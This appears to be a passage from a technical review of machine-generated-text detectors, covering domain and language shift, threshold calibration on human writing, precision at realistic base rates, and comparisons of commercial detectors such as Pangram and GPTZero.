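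A simple model explains how a detector can rank texts well and still make such errors. The classification head computes a score z for "machine" from the encoder's vector, and the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Suppose human texts in the training domains have a z of about −5 and machine texts about 5. A new domain changes the vectors of all its texts in a similar way, and suppose this adds 8 to every z:

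| Text | z, familiar domain | Probability of "machine" | z, new domain | Probability of "machine" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −5 | 0.007 | 3 | 0.953 |
| Machine | 5 | 0.993 | 13 | 0.999998 |

The order of the texts is unchanged, so the AUROC is still 1, but the detector now labels every human text as machine-generated with high confidence. The best threshold has moved from a probability of 0.5 to about 0.9997. In real data, scores shift by different amounts for different texts, so the AUROC falls too. If the scores for human and machine text were normally distributed with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.934 would allow an accuracy of about 86 percent. The detectors achieved 69 percent, so much of the loss comes from the threshold.

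Detectors can also err by labeling machine text as human, as they tended to do in Wang and colleagues' experiments with texts from new domains and generators. A user can't assume that a detector in an unfamiliar domain will err toward flagging text as machine-generated.

An encoder not fine-tuned for detection can have similarly low accuracy because it barely separates human from machine text. Zero-shot multilingual BERT flagged over 99 percent of both the human and the machine texts in Bengali, and its AUROC was only 0.58, so a better threshold would have helped little. The fine-tuned detectors on MAGE, by contrast, separated the classes well but labeled many human texts as machine-generated because of where their thresholds were set.

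The classifiers' confident errors also make their probabilities less accurate than assigning 0.5 to every text, which would give a Brier score of 0.25. A human text with a score of at least 0.95 contributes a squared error of at least 0.90, so the 3,019 such texts alone bring the Brier score to at least 0.27.

### Adapting with ten labelled texts per class

Shen and colleagues tried to recover the lost performance with ten human and ten machine texts from the held-out domain. Their method prepares low-rank adapters to learn quickly from so few texts. In each of 2,000 practice rounds, the software picks several of the nine training domains, takes three small training steps on ten texts per class from each, and measures the loss on other texts from the same domain. It then adjusts the adapters' starting weights to reduce the loss after three steps. For the held-out domain, it starts from the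 final adjusted weights and takes three steps on the twenty texts.

On average, this raised TPR at 1 percent FPR from 58.8 to 62.5 percent. Combining the adapted detector with the original one raised it to 69.0 percent, about half of the way back to the 80.1 percent on familiar domains. The combined score is

p̂ = w · p + (1 − w) · q, with w = 2 · |p − 0.5|

where p is the original detector's probability and q the adapted one's. The more confident the original detector is, the more its answer counts.

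When p is 0.95, w is 0.9, so the combined score is at least 0.855 whatever score the adapted detector gives. At a threshold of 0.5, the combination would therefore still flag all 3,019 human texts. It improves the ranking of texts near the top of the scale, but a user benefits only after raising the threshold into that range, which requires labelled human texts from the new domain.

The new labels may also matter less than the practice rounds. When Shen and colleagues adapted the MAGE detector to HC3, TPR at 1 percent FPR stayed between 86.4 and 87.7 percent whether they used 5, 10, 20 or 50 texts per class. They conclude that the gain comes mainly from the prepared starting point. They didn't compare these results with a version that used no labelled texts, so it's unclear whether even five were necessary. Adaptation alone also did slightly worse on HC3 than the original detector, which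 reached 89.6 percent, although combining the two reached 92.1 percent. The held-out domain experiments used a single random seed for the original detector, so small differences between methods may be due to chance.

Ordinary fine-tuning on more texts from the new domain can recover much more accuracy. On FAID's essays, additional training on the validation set raised RoBERTa's accuracy from 72.7 to 91.5 percent.

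### New languages

How well a multilingual detector works in a language missing from its training data depends on the languages and the training texts. *MULTITuDE* tested this on news articles, so the domain stayed the same. The table gives the average macro F1 of its multilingual models, including XLM-RoBERTa, for seven of the eleven test languages.

| Trained on | English | Spanish | Russian | German | Ukrainian | Arabic | Chinese |
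|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| Spanish | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Russian | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| All three | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Training a classifier on one language helps it detect machine-generated text in related languages, most clearly between Russian and Ukrainian. English is the usual training language, but it was the worst one for most other languages. Training on Spanish worked better than training on English even for German, although English and German are both Germanic. Tripling the English training text raised the score for Arabic only from 0.54 to 0.56, while adding Spanish and Russian text raised it to 0.85.

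The best XLM-RoBERTa detector, trained on all three languages and eight generators, had an AUROC of 0.966 over the whole test set, but at the default threshold it flagged 42 percent of the human articles as machine-generated. The training data contained far more machine texts than human ones, which may have biased its scores toward "machine".

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa on ChatGPT's texts in one language at a time. The detector trained on English was 98.6 percent accurate in English, 97.5 percent in Chinese and 96.5 percent in Arabic, but only 57.7 percent in Urdu. The detector trained on Urdu news was 99.9 percent accurate in Urdu and between 50.0 and 51.0 percent accurate in each of the other six languages. Random guessing on 1,000 texts would typically give accuracies further from 50 percent, so the detector probably gave nearly every text the same label, as some untrained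 encoders do.

The Urdu texts in M4 are news, the Chinese texts are answers to questions, and the Arabic texts are Wikipedia articles. Because the domain usually changes along with the language, these results can't be attributed to language alone. When Wang and colleagues trained on all seven languages together, accuracy was at least 95 percent in every language except Bulgarian, where it was 83.4 percent.

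Results were better in the 2026 benchmark by Wu and colleagues, where the English-trained XLM-RoBERTa kept a macro F1 of at least 94.8 in every other language. Its training set had about 24,000 texts from six kinds of writing, while the standard English sets in *MULTITuDE* had about 2,000 news articles per generator. Since tripling the number of English articles hardly helped in *MULTITuDE*, variety may matter more than quantity. The 2026 test also changed only the language, without the change of domain in M4.

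Binoculars' macro F1 drops less than the fine-tuned encoders' in most of these tests, but it starts so much lower that an encoder can lose 20 points and still match it. In the same benchmark, Binoculars scores 75.9 on the main test, 75.5 across domains, 75.9 across generators and 73.7 across languages.

Training in the target language is the safer choice. *CEAID* (Macko and Kopal, 2025) compared combinations of training languages and found that detectors fine-tuned in Central European languages were the most accurate on those languages and the hardest to evade. In *IndicDetect*, XLM-RoBERTa-large fine-tuned for Hindi, Telugu and Tamil had an F1 of at least 95.7 across domains and 96.2 across generators. On altered texts, its AUROC stayed above 99.3 in all three languages, but its F1 in Hindi fell to 61.3, which suggests a misplaced decision threshold.

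### New generators

Detectors soon have to classify text from models that didn't exist when they were trained. Pu and colleagues studied this in 2023 with 13 generators, from GPT-1 to GPT-4, and found that detectors often transfer from a medium-sized model to a larger one of the same family. A detector trained on LLaMA 7B was 1.1 points better at recognising news texts by LLaMA 13B than one trained on LLaMA 13B. Transfer from 13B to 7B lost 1.2 points. A detector trained on GPT-3 lost 3.6 points when tested on GPT-4, and one trained on GPT-4 lost 5.5 when tested on GPT-3. Pu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model makes similar mistakes but a wider range of them, so a detector trained on its text can recognise text from both.

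A detector trained on all 13 generators correctly classified 88.2 percent of news texts in a test with GPT-4 as the generator. Leaving GPT-4 and LLaMA 13B out of the training data lowered this to 84.6 percent. Leaving out GPT-3 and GPT-4 lowered it to 42.7 percent, which is below chance. On a balanced test, this means the features the detector learned from the other 11 generators led it to flag a larger share of human texts than of GPT-4 texts, by about 15 percentage points.

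A hold-out test should therefore exclude both a generator and closely related models from training. Otherwise, a detector can appear ready for new models when it has only been tested on one similar to those it was trained on. *MULTITuDE* found two families of related models among its eight generators. One consisted of OpenAI's models and two open models trained on their output, and the other consisted of three models from Meta. Detectors that did well on one family tended to do poorly on the other. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026), which used a classifier based on text features instead of an encoder, likewise found that detectors transfer well within a cluster of related GPT models.

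A classifier can remain accurate after an update to the model it was trained to detect. Wang and colleagues trained XLM-RoBERTa on ChatGPT's Reddit answers from March 2023, and it had an F1 of 99.4 on answers from that September. Text from a new generation of models may be harder to detect. *Relational Over-Regularization* (2026) presents a detector based on how much the transitions between sentences vary. It was 89.5 percent accurate on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 92.3 percent on Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, neither of which was in its training data. It falsely flagged only 0.66 percent of human texts, so most of its errors were missed machine texts. It did much worse on GPT-5, whose sentence transitions are unusually uniform, and adding GPT-5's texts to the training data only partly solved the problem.

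Training-free detectors also depend on particular models. In *Can We Trust LLM Detectors?*, Sandhan, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) found that supervised detectors degrade sharply outside their training domain and that training-free ones are very sensitive to the choice of scoring model.

### New writing tasks

People often ask a language model to continue, summarise or reword existing text rather than write something from scratch. The output tends to be closer to human writing because the model works from human material. *TSM-Bench* measures how this affects detection by mDeBERTa, with GPT-4o as the generator. Its "editing tasks" data combine opening paragraphs, which GPT-4o wrote from retrieved facts, with summaries of articles. For the other three collections, GPT-4o followed simple, general prompts. The table shows accuracy on English text, in percent.

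| Trained on | Editing tasks | Generic Wikipedia | Generic news | Generic reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing tasks | 90.7 | 92.8 | 88.8 | 87.5 |
| Generic Wikipedia | 50.2 | 100.0 | 79.7 | 61.0 |
| Generic news | 68.2 | 81.5 | 100.0 | 72.8 |
| Generic reviews | 73.3 | 72.3 | 88.0 | 99.3 |

Detectors trained on the editing tasks work on all four collections, including two from outside Wikipedia. Those trained on generic text are almost perfect on the same kind of text but score at most 73.3 percent on the editing tasks. Training on the editing tasks probably transfers better because this harder data has fewer obvious shortcuts, so the detector has to learn subtler features that generic text also contains.

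The pattern is less clear in other languages. In Vietnamese, classifiers trained on generic Wikipedia text scored 75.8 percent on the editing tasks, while those trained on the editing tasks scored only 61.8 percent on news. In Portuguese, classifiers trained on generic Wikipedia text scored 50.8 percent on the editing tasks, as in English, but over 96 percent on generic news and reviews.

Detectors trained on one editing task also transfer poorly to the others. A detector trained on English summaries was 82.9 percent accurate on opening paragraphs and 73.6 percent accurate on paragraphs that a human began and GPT-4o continued. A detector trained on the continued paragraphs was 92.0 percent accurate on that task but between 49.8 and 50.2 percent accurate on the other three. The researchers recommend training on a mixture of tasks.

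Downloaded detectors also lost accuracy. The small encoder e5-small, which had done well in an earlier competition, correctly classified 98 percent of the generic Wikipedia texts but only 68 to 70 percent of the paragraphs and summaries. Binoculars fell from 97 percent to between 47 and 58 percent.

For the lightest edits, better training data may not help much. In *WETBench* (Quaremba, Black and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the benchmark, four language models removed bias from Wikipedia sentences. The human edits that served as examples deleted only about 14 percent of the words in an English sentence and added 7 percent, and the models learned to make similarly small changes. Encoders trained and tested on this task were right 61 percent of the time on English sentences and 77 percent on whole paragraphs, where small changes add up. Since the training and test texts came from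 the same source, the low score on sentences points to a weak signal rather than a mismatch between training and use.

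## Setting the threshold and reporting the errors

Most detectors flag a text if its score is at least 0.5. At that threshold, the detectors that Shen and colleagues tested on unfamiliar domains flagged most human texts, although their average AUROC was above 0.9. A user can prevent many such errors by choosing a threshold that gives a set false-positive rate on a sample of human writing, which requires no machine texts.

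### Why 0.5 is rarely the right threshold

A high AUROC doesn't show how many human texts score above 0.5. That threshold is the best choice only if the scores are accurate probabilities and both kinds of error do equal harm. Suppose a false accusation does c times as much harm as a missed machine text. If a text has a probability p of being machine-generated, flagging it has an expected harm of (1 − p) · c, and passing it has an expected harm of p. Flagging does less harm only if

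p > c / (c + 1)

For c = 1 the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is 19 times as harmful, it rises to 0.95.

The same score can mean very different things in different detectors. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 public detectors with their default settings on academic manuscripts that non-native English speakers had written before ChatGPT. OpenAI's old RoBERTa detector flagged 93.1 percent of them, Fast-DetectGPT 25.2 percent, and Binoculars almost none. After professional editors had lightly corrected the manuscripts, the share flagged by the MAGE detector fell from 16.7 to 7.6 percent, while Fast-DetectGPT's share rose to 31.6 percent. The study can't show which detector is best, because all the manuscripts are human-written and a detector that never flags anything would get a perfect score.

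### Calibrating on human writing

The following procedure sets a threshold for a chosen false-positive rate:

1. Choose an acceptable rate α, such as 1 percent.
2. Collect human texts of the same language, genre and length as the texts to be checked. They should predate ChatGPT and must not come from the training data.
3. Score these m texts and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Use the score at position k = (1 − α)(m + 1), rounded up, as the threshold. The detector flags any text that scores higher.
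5. Apply the threshold unchanged to a second set of human texts and report the share flagged, with a confidence interval. Report the share of machine texts caught at the same threshold.

*How Short Is Too Short?* (Janga and Zhan, 2026) sets the threshold by ranking the calibration scores. With 999 human calibration texts and a target false-positive rate of 1 percent, the threshold is the 990th-lowest score. The score of a new human text from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 1,000 possible positions among the calibration scores. Ten of those positions are above the threshold, so the average false-positive rate is 1 percent. This holds for any detector, however inaccurate, but only if the new texts resemble the calibration texts.

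Length is a common way for them to differ. Many statistical detectors average a value over all n tokens of a text, and averages over fewer tokens vary more. If a threshold has a false-positive rate of α at n₀ tokens, its rate at n tokens is approximately

FPR(n) = 1 − Φ(z · √(n/n₀))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. A rate of 1 percent becomes 5.0 percent at half the length and 12.2 percent at a quarter.

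The formula assumes that human texts have the same average score at every length. This was true of Binoculars in Janga and Zhan's tests, but a threshold set to flag 5 percent of human texts at 200 tokens still flagged 29.4 percent at 10 tokens. For average log-likelihood, the same procedure flagged only 1.0 percent at 10 tokens, because very short human texts were much less predictable to the scoring model. Separate thresholds for each length brought the average false positive rate back to 5 percent for both detectors. But Binoculars then caught only 10.5 percent of machine texts at 10 tokens, compared with 59.1 percent at 200. Janga and Zhan suggest that a detector should give no verdict at lengths where it catches too few machine texts.

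Mixing genres in the calibration set can hide similar problems. At 50 tokens, Janga and Zhan's shared threshold for log-likelihood flagged 13.2 percent of human-written texts from Wikipedia and 0.8 percent of those from news. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set thresholds for eight detectors on 2,000 human texts from one benchmark, allowing a false-positive rate of at most 5 percent. On the multilingual benchmark by Wu and colleagues, the same thresholds flagged between 3.87 and 30.20 percent of human texts, depending on the detector.

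### A test on Kazakh

Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, calibrated detectors for Kazakh, which several leading commercial detectors don't list as supported. The study has 3,811 human-written passages from Wikipedia, news sites, general web pages and sites that publish student essays and reports. Nearly all are between 120 and 320 words long, and all date from before ChatGPT's release.

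Another 5,597 passages come from nine generators. Some are entirely machine-written, and others are human texts that a model continued, polished or translated. The machine texts for training came from gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.8-27B and two Gemini models. Two Gemma 4 models and two models built for Kazakh, KazLLM and Sherkala, appear only in the tests of the main detectors. The ninth generator is a translation system. Ozaman grouped the human passages by topic and kept each topic entirely in either the training or the test data.

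The study compares three kinds of detector:

- Binoculars, Fast-DetectGPT and other token statistics, with scoring models from four families
- XLM-RoBERTa and mDeBERTa, fine-tuned on the Kazakh training texts
- five English-trained detectors that anyone can download, used with their default threshold of 0.5

Ozaman set the threshold for the fine-tuned encoders on 391 human passages about topics left out of training. The token statistics need no training, so Ozaman could use all the human training passages to set their threshold. Kazakh is officially moving from the Cyrillic alphabet to a Latin one, so a detector has to convert all text to one script before scoring it.

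The table shows results for 1,530 human test passages and 1,274 machine passages from the four training generators. For the 50-word column, Ozaman cut 394 of the human passages to their first 50 words. "Calibrated" means a threshold set for a 1 percent false-positive rate.

| Detector | Threshold | AUROC | Human texts flagged | Human texts flagged, 50 words | Machine texts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
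| mDeBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.5 | 0.998 | 7.6% | 24.4% | 100.0% |
| mDeBERTa, fine-tuned | Calibrated | 0.998 | 0.8% | 1.0% | 98.8% |
| XLM-RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 0.5 | 0.998 | 9.9% | 21.1% | 99.9% |
| Binoculars with Gemma-4-E2B | Calibrated | 0.931 | 0.8% | 3.0% | 50.3% |
| Binoculars with Qwen3-4B | Calibrated | 0.509 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 1.3% |
| Fakespot RoBERTa | 0.5 | 0.621 | 25.5% | 87.6% | 35.2% |
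| TMR RoBERTa | 0.5 | 0.292 | 81.4% | 14.2% | 52.2% |
| HC3 RoBERTa | 0.5 | 0.499 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Calibration removed about nine tenths of mDeBERTa's false flags on full passages and lowered the share of machine texts it caught by 1.2 points. On 50-word excerpts, calibration lowered that share from 99.5 to 67.5 percent. The high error rate on short human texts comes partly from the training data. About 18.5 percent of the machine passages had fewer than 120 words, compared with 0.5 percent of the human ones, so mDeBERTa could learn to associate short texts with machine writing.

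Calibrating thresholds to a 1 percent false-positive rate on Kazakh text did not help the downloadable detectors, none of which detected more than 1.3 percent of the machine-generated passages. TMR RoBERTa tends to give human texts higher machine-likelihood scores than machine-generated ones, and HC3 RoBERTa avoids false positives only because it labels everything human.

Binoculars caught half of the machine texts with Gemma-4-E2B as the scoring model but was at chance with Qwen3-4B. How well the scoring model handles the language is probably part of the reason, since Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC rose from 0.808 to 0.849 when its scoring model, mGPT, had extra pretraining on Kazakh.

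### How far the Kazakh results can be trusted

The calibrated encoders' detection rates vary with the random seed used in training. Three mDeBERTa models that differed only in seed detected between 89.3 and 99.8 percent of the machine texts. In a version trained on both scripts, the range was 32.4 to 99.7 percent. These models give most machine texts, and a few human ones, a score just below 1. The calibrated threshold can fall within this narrow band, where a tiny shift changes the labels of many texts. Ozaman therefore averaged the probabilities of three models for every fine-tuned result, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

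mDeBERTa also did poorly on the two Kazakh-built models. At the calibrated threshold, it caught 40 of 85 passages by KazLLM and 47 of 75 by Sherkala, compared with at least 96.8 percent for every other text generator. The KazLLM result is very uncertain. Its 95 percent interval runs from 36 to 58 percent if the threshold is taken as given, and from 5 to 80 percent if it also reflects the choice of calibration texts. Both models are small and derive from Llama 3.1, so their focus on Kazakh may not be what makes them hard to detect. Adding their output to the training data raised detection to 76.5 and 80.0 percent, but at a threshold of 0.5 the new detector flagged 82.2 percent of the 50-word human excerpts.

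The human sample has flaws too. After completing the benchmark, Ozaman, a native speaker, read 52 of the human passages and judged only 33 to be valid examples. Of the rest, twelve were broken or cut off, five read like machine translation, and two contained website boilerplate or Russian. Only six of the 13 passages from educational sites were valid. The false-positive rates therefore describe Kazakh text as it appears online, and the rates for students' own essays may differ. These defects don't explain the downloadable detectors' errors, since TMR RoBERTa flagged 28 of the 33 valid passages.

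The AUROC of 0.998 is probably higher than it would be on real submissions. The human passages are excerpts from longer pages, while the machine passages are complete texts. A logistic regression on 23 surface features, such as punctuation and variation in sentence length, had an AUROC of 0.979. The encoders may therefore be partly detecting the form of the passages rather than who wrote them.

### What share of the flags is correct

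For a teacher looking at a flagged essay, the false-positive rate matters less than precision, the share of flags that are correct. Precision depends on π, the share of machine text among all the texts checked:

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

Ozaman's final detector, AINA-KK-Det, flags a text if either mDeBERTa or Binoculars scores it above a calibrated threshold. It wrongly flags 0.9 percent of the human test passages and catches about 84 percent of all the machine-generated ones, including those from generators it wasn't trained on. Fakespot RoBERTa wrongly flags 25.5 percent of the human passages and catches about 36 percent of the machine-generated ones.

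Suppose a university checks 10,000 texts, of which 5 percent, or 500, are machine-generated:

| Detector | Machine texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fakespot RoBERTa at 0.5 | 179 | 2,422 | 6.9% |
| mDeBERTa at 0.5 | 494 | 722 | 41% |
| mDeBERTa, calibrated | 474 | 76 | 86% |
| AINA-KK-Det | 421 | 87 | 82.9% |

A flag multiplies the odds that a text is machine-generated by TPR/FPR. When 5 percent of texts are machine-generated, the odds start at 1 to 19. A Fakespot flag multiplies them by only 1.4 and an AINA-KK-Det flag by about 92. The resulting probabilities that a flagged text is machine-generated match the 6.9 and 82.9 percent that Ozaman reports.

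The 82.9 percent is uncertain because the 95 percent interval for AINA-KK-Det's false-positive rate runs from 0.4 to 2.7 percent. At 2.7 percent, only 62 percent of its flags would be correct. Another reason is that Ozaman chose the detector's design after seeing test results. On the calibration texts, when each topic was judged by thresholds set on the other topics, the false-positive rate was 1.5 percent. At that rate, about 75 percent of the flags would be correct.

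A detector's precision also changes with the share of machine-generated texts in the set it classifies. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) gives the example of a detector that classifies 95 percent of human essays and 95 percent of machine essays correctly. About 16 percent of its flags are correct if 1 percent of the essays are machine-generated, and 95 percent are correct if half are.

For the same reason, a score of "98% AI" does not mean a 98 percent chance that a machine wrote the text. Even if the score is accurate on balanced data, where it corresponds to odds of 49 to 1, the odds fall to 49 to 19 when only 5 percent of the texts are machine-generated, which is a 72 percent chance.

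The actual share of machine text varies widely. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimate that about 24 percent of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share was 11.6 percent on the most central domains and 27.5 percent on the least connected ones. They corrected for detector errors, using pages from before 2022 to estimate false-positive rates. A user can make a simple version of this correction:

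π = (share flagged − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example above, Fakespot flags 26 percent of all texts, but the formula recovers the true share of 5 percent. The formula works only if both error rates apply to the texts being classified.

### How many human texts a claim needs

A false-positive rate of 1 percent is hard to establish because it depends on the few human texts with the highest scores. Janga and Zhan simulated calibration sets of different sizes, each with a target rate of 1 percent. The table shows the range that contained the actual rate in 95 percent of the simulations.

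| Human texts for calibration | Actual false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| 50 | No valid threshold |
| 100 | 0.02% to 3.71% |
| 200 | 0.09% to 2.40% |
| 500 | 0.28% to 2.15% |
| 1,000 | 0.52% to 1.78% |
| 2,000 | 0.64% to 1.37% |

With fewer than 99 texts, the rule gives a position beyond the end of the list. Ozaman's 391 passages give an estimated range of 0.4 to 2.6 percent for the actual rate. The range is wide because 1 percent of 391 is only about four passages.

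Testing a finished detector has the same problem, as the earlier example with 24 human texts showed. The highest false-positive rate that would still produce no false flags among n independent human texts 5 percent of the time is

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested the commercial detectors Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts, found no false flags and reported a "zero false positive rate". At 95 percent confidence, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent. Showing that it is below 1 percent would require 299 human texts with no false flags, and showing that it is below 0.1 percent would require almost 3,000.

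If some texts are flagged, the Clopper–Pearson method gives the corresponding upper bound. In *NormDetect*, Cui, Meng and Tang (2026) use this method to check each genre separately. They set a threshold on 3,000 human texts and then test it on 7,521 others from eight genres. A detector passes if the upper bound is at most 1 percent in every genre and overall.

This test can fail a detector because a genre has too few texts. Binoculars passed with seven false flags in total, while RADAR, a trained detector, failed with two because its highest bound was 1.20 percent. That bound is consistent with both flags being among the 521 reviews, the smallest group. Two false flags among the 1,000 texts of any other genre would have given a bound of 0.63 percent.

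### Commercial detectors

*Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared three commercial detectors with an open RoBERTa model. The comparison used 1,992 human passages from before 2020 and the same number from each of GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The human passages were news articles, blog posts, product and restaurant reviews, résumés and excerpts from novels.

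The ranges in the table cover the four generators. For the last two columns, Jabarian and Imas chose thresholds that kept the false-positive rate at or near a fixed limit.

| Detector | Human texts flagged at 0.5 | Machine texts missed at 0.5 | Missed with a 1% limit | Missed with a 0.5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 0.00% | 1.3–2.7% | 0.1–0.3% | 0.1–0.4% |
| GPTZero | 0.71% | 0.3–2.9% | 0.2–2.9% | 100% |
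| Originality.ai | 0.11% | 2.7–37.3% | 0.4–13.7% | 0.8–23.0% |
| RoBERTa | 95.03% | 0.5–1.8% | Over 99% | Over 99% |

GPTZero flagged the same 0.71 percent of human passages, or about 14, at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.9. Apparently no threshold flags fewer of these passages and still catches machine texts, so GPTZero's 100 percent doesn't mean that it ranks texts badly.

The RoBERTa model is OpenAI's old GPT-2 detector, so its failure isn't evidence about how an encoder fine-tuned on current generators would perform. The 95 percent is close to the 93.1 percent that Park and colleagues found, but the same detector flagged only 11.8 percent of Ozaman's human passages. The difference in language may explain this gap, or the software may have read the wrong one of the detector's two outputs. A user can check for that error by testing the detector on a few known GPT-2 texts.

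Pangram's results are impressive, but they don't establish how often it would flag human writing in other uses. It flagged none of the 1,992 human passages, which puts the upper bound on its false flag rate at 0.15 percent for this mix, half of which is excerpts from novels. For the 100 restaurant reviews alone, the bound is 3.0 percent. The researchers also chose the thresholds for the fixed limits using the same passages they tested on, so those results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new passages. The human passages come from public datasets, which the companies may have used in training.

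*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026), a newer comparison, also ranks Pangram first, with a score of 0.982 at a threshold of 0.5, ahead of GPTZero at 0.909. But it finds that Originality.ai tends to flag human text, whereas in the Chicago study Originality.ai rarely did so and missed many machine-generated texts instead.

For a university, a test on its own applicants' essays is more informative. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) ran GPTZero and Pangram on essays submitted to an American master's program from 2020 to 2022, almost all before ChatGPT's release. GPTZero labeled between 0.1 and 0.3 percent of the essays each year as "AI" with high confidence. Including "mixed" and lower-confidence labels raised the flagged share to between 1.0 and 1.6 percent.

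Each applicant wrote several essays, so the share of applicants with at least one false flag was higher, at 0.5 to 1.4 percent under the strict definition and 4.7 to 6.8 percent under the loose one. If errors are independent, a person who submits k texts has a 1 − (1 − FPR)ᵏ chance of at least one false flag, where FPR is the false-positive rate. At an FPR of 1 percent, that chance is about 5 percent for five texts and nearly 10 percent for ten.
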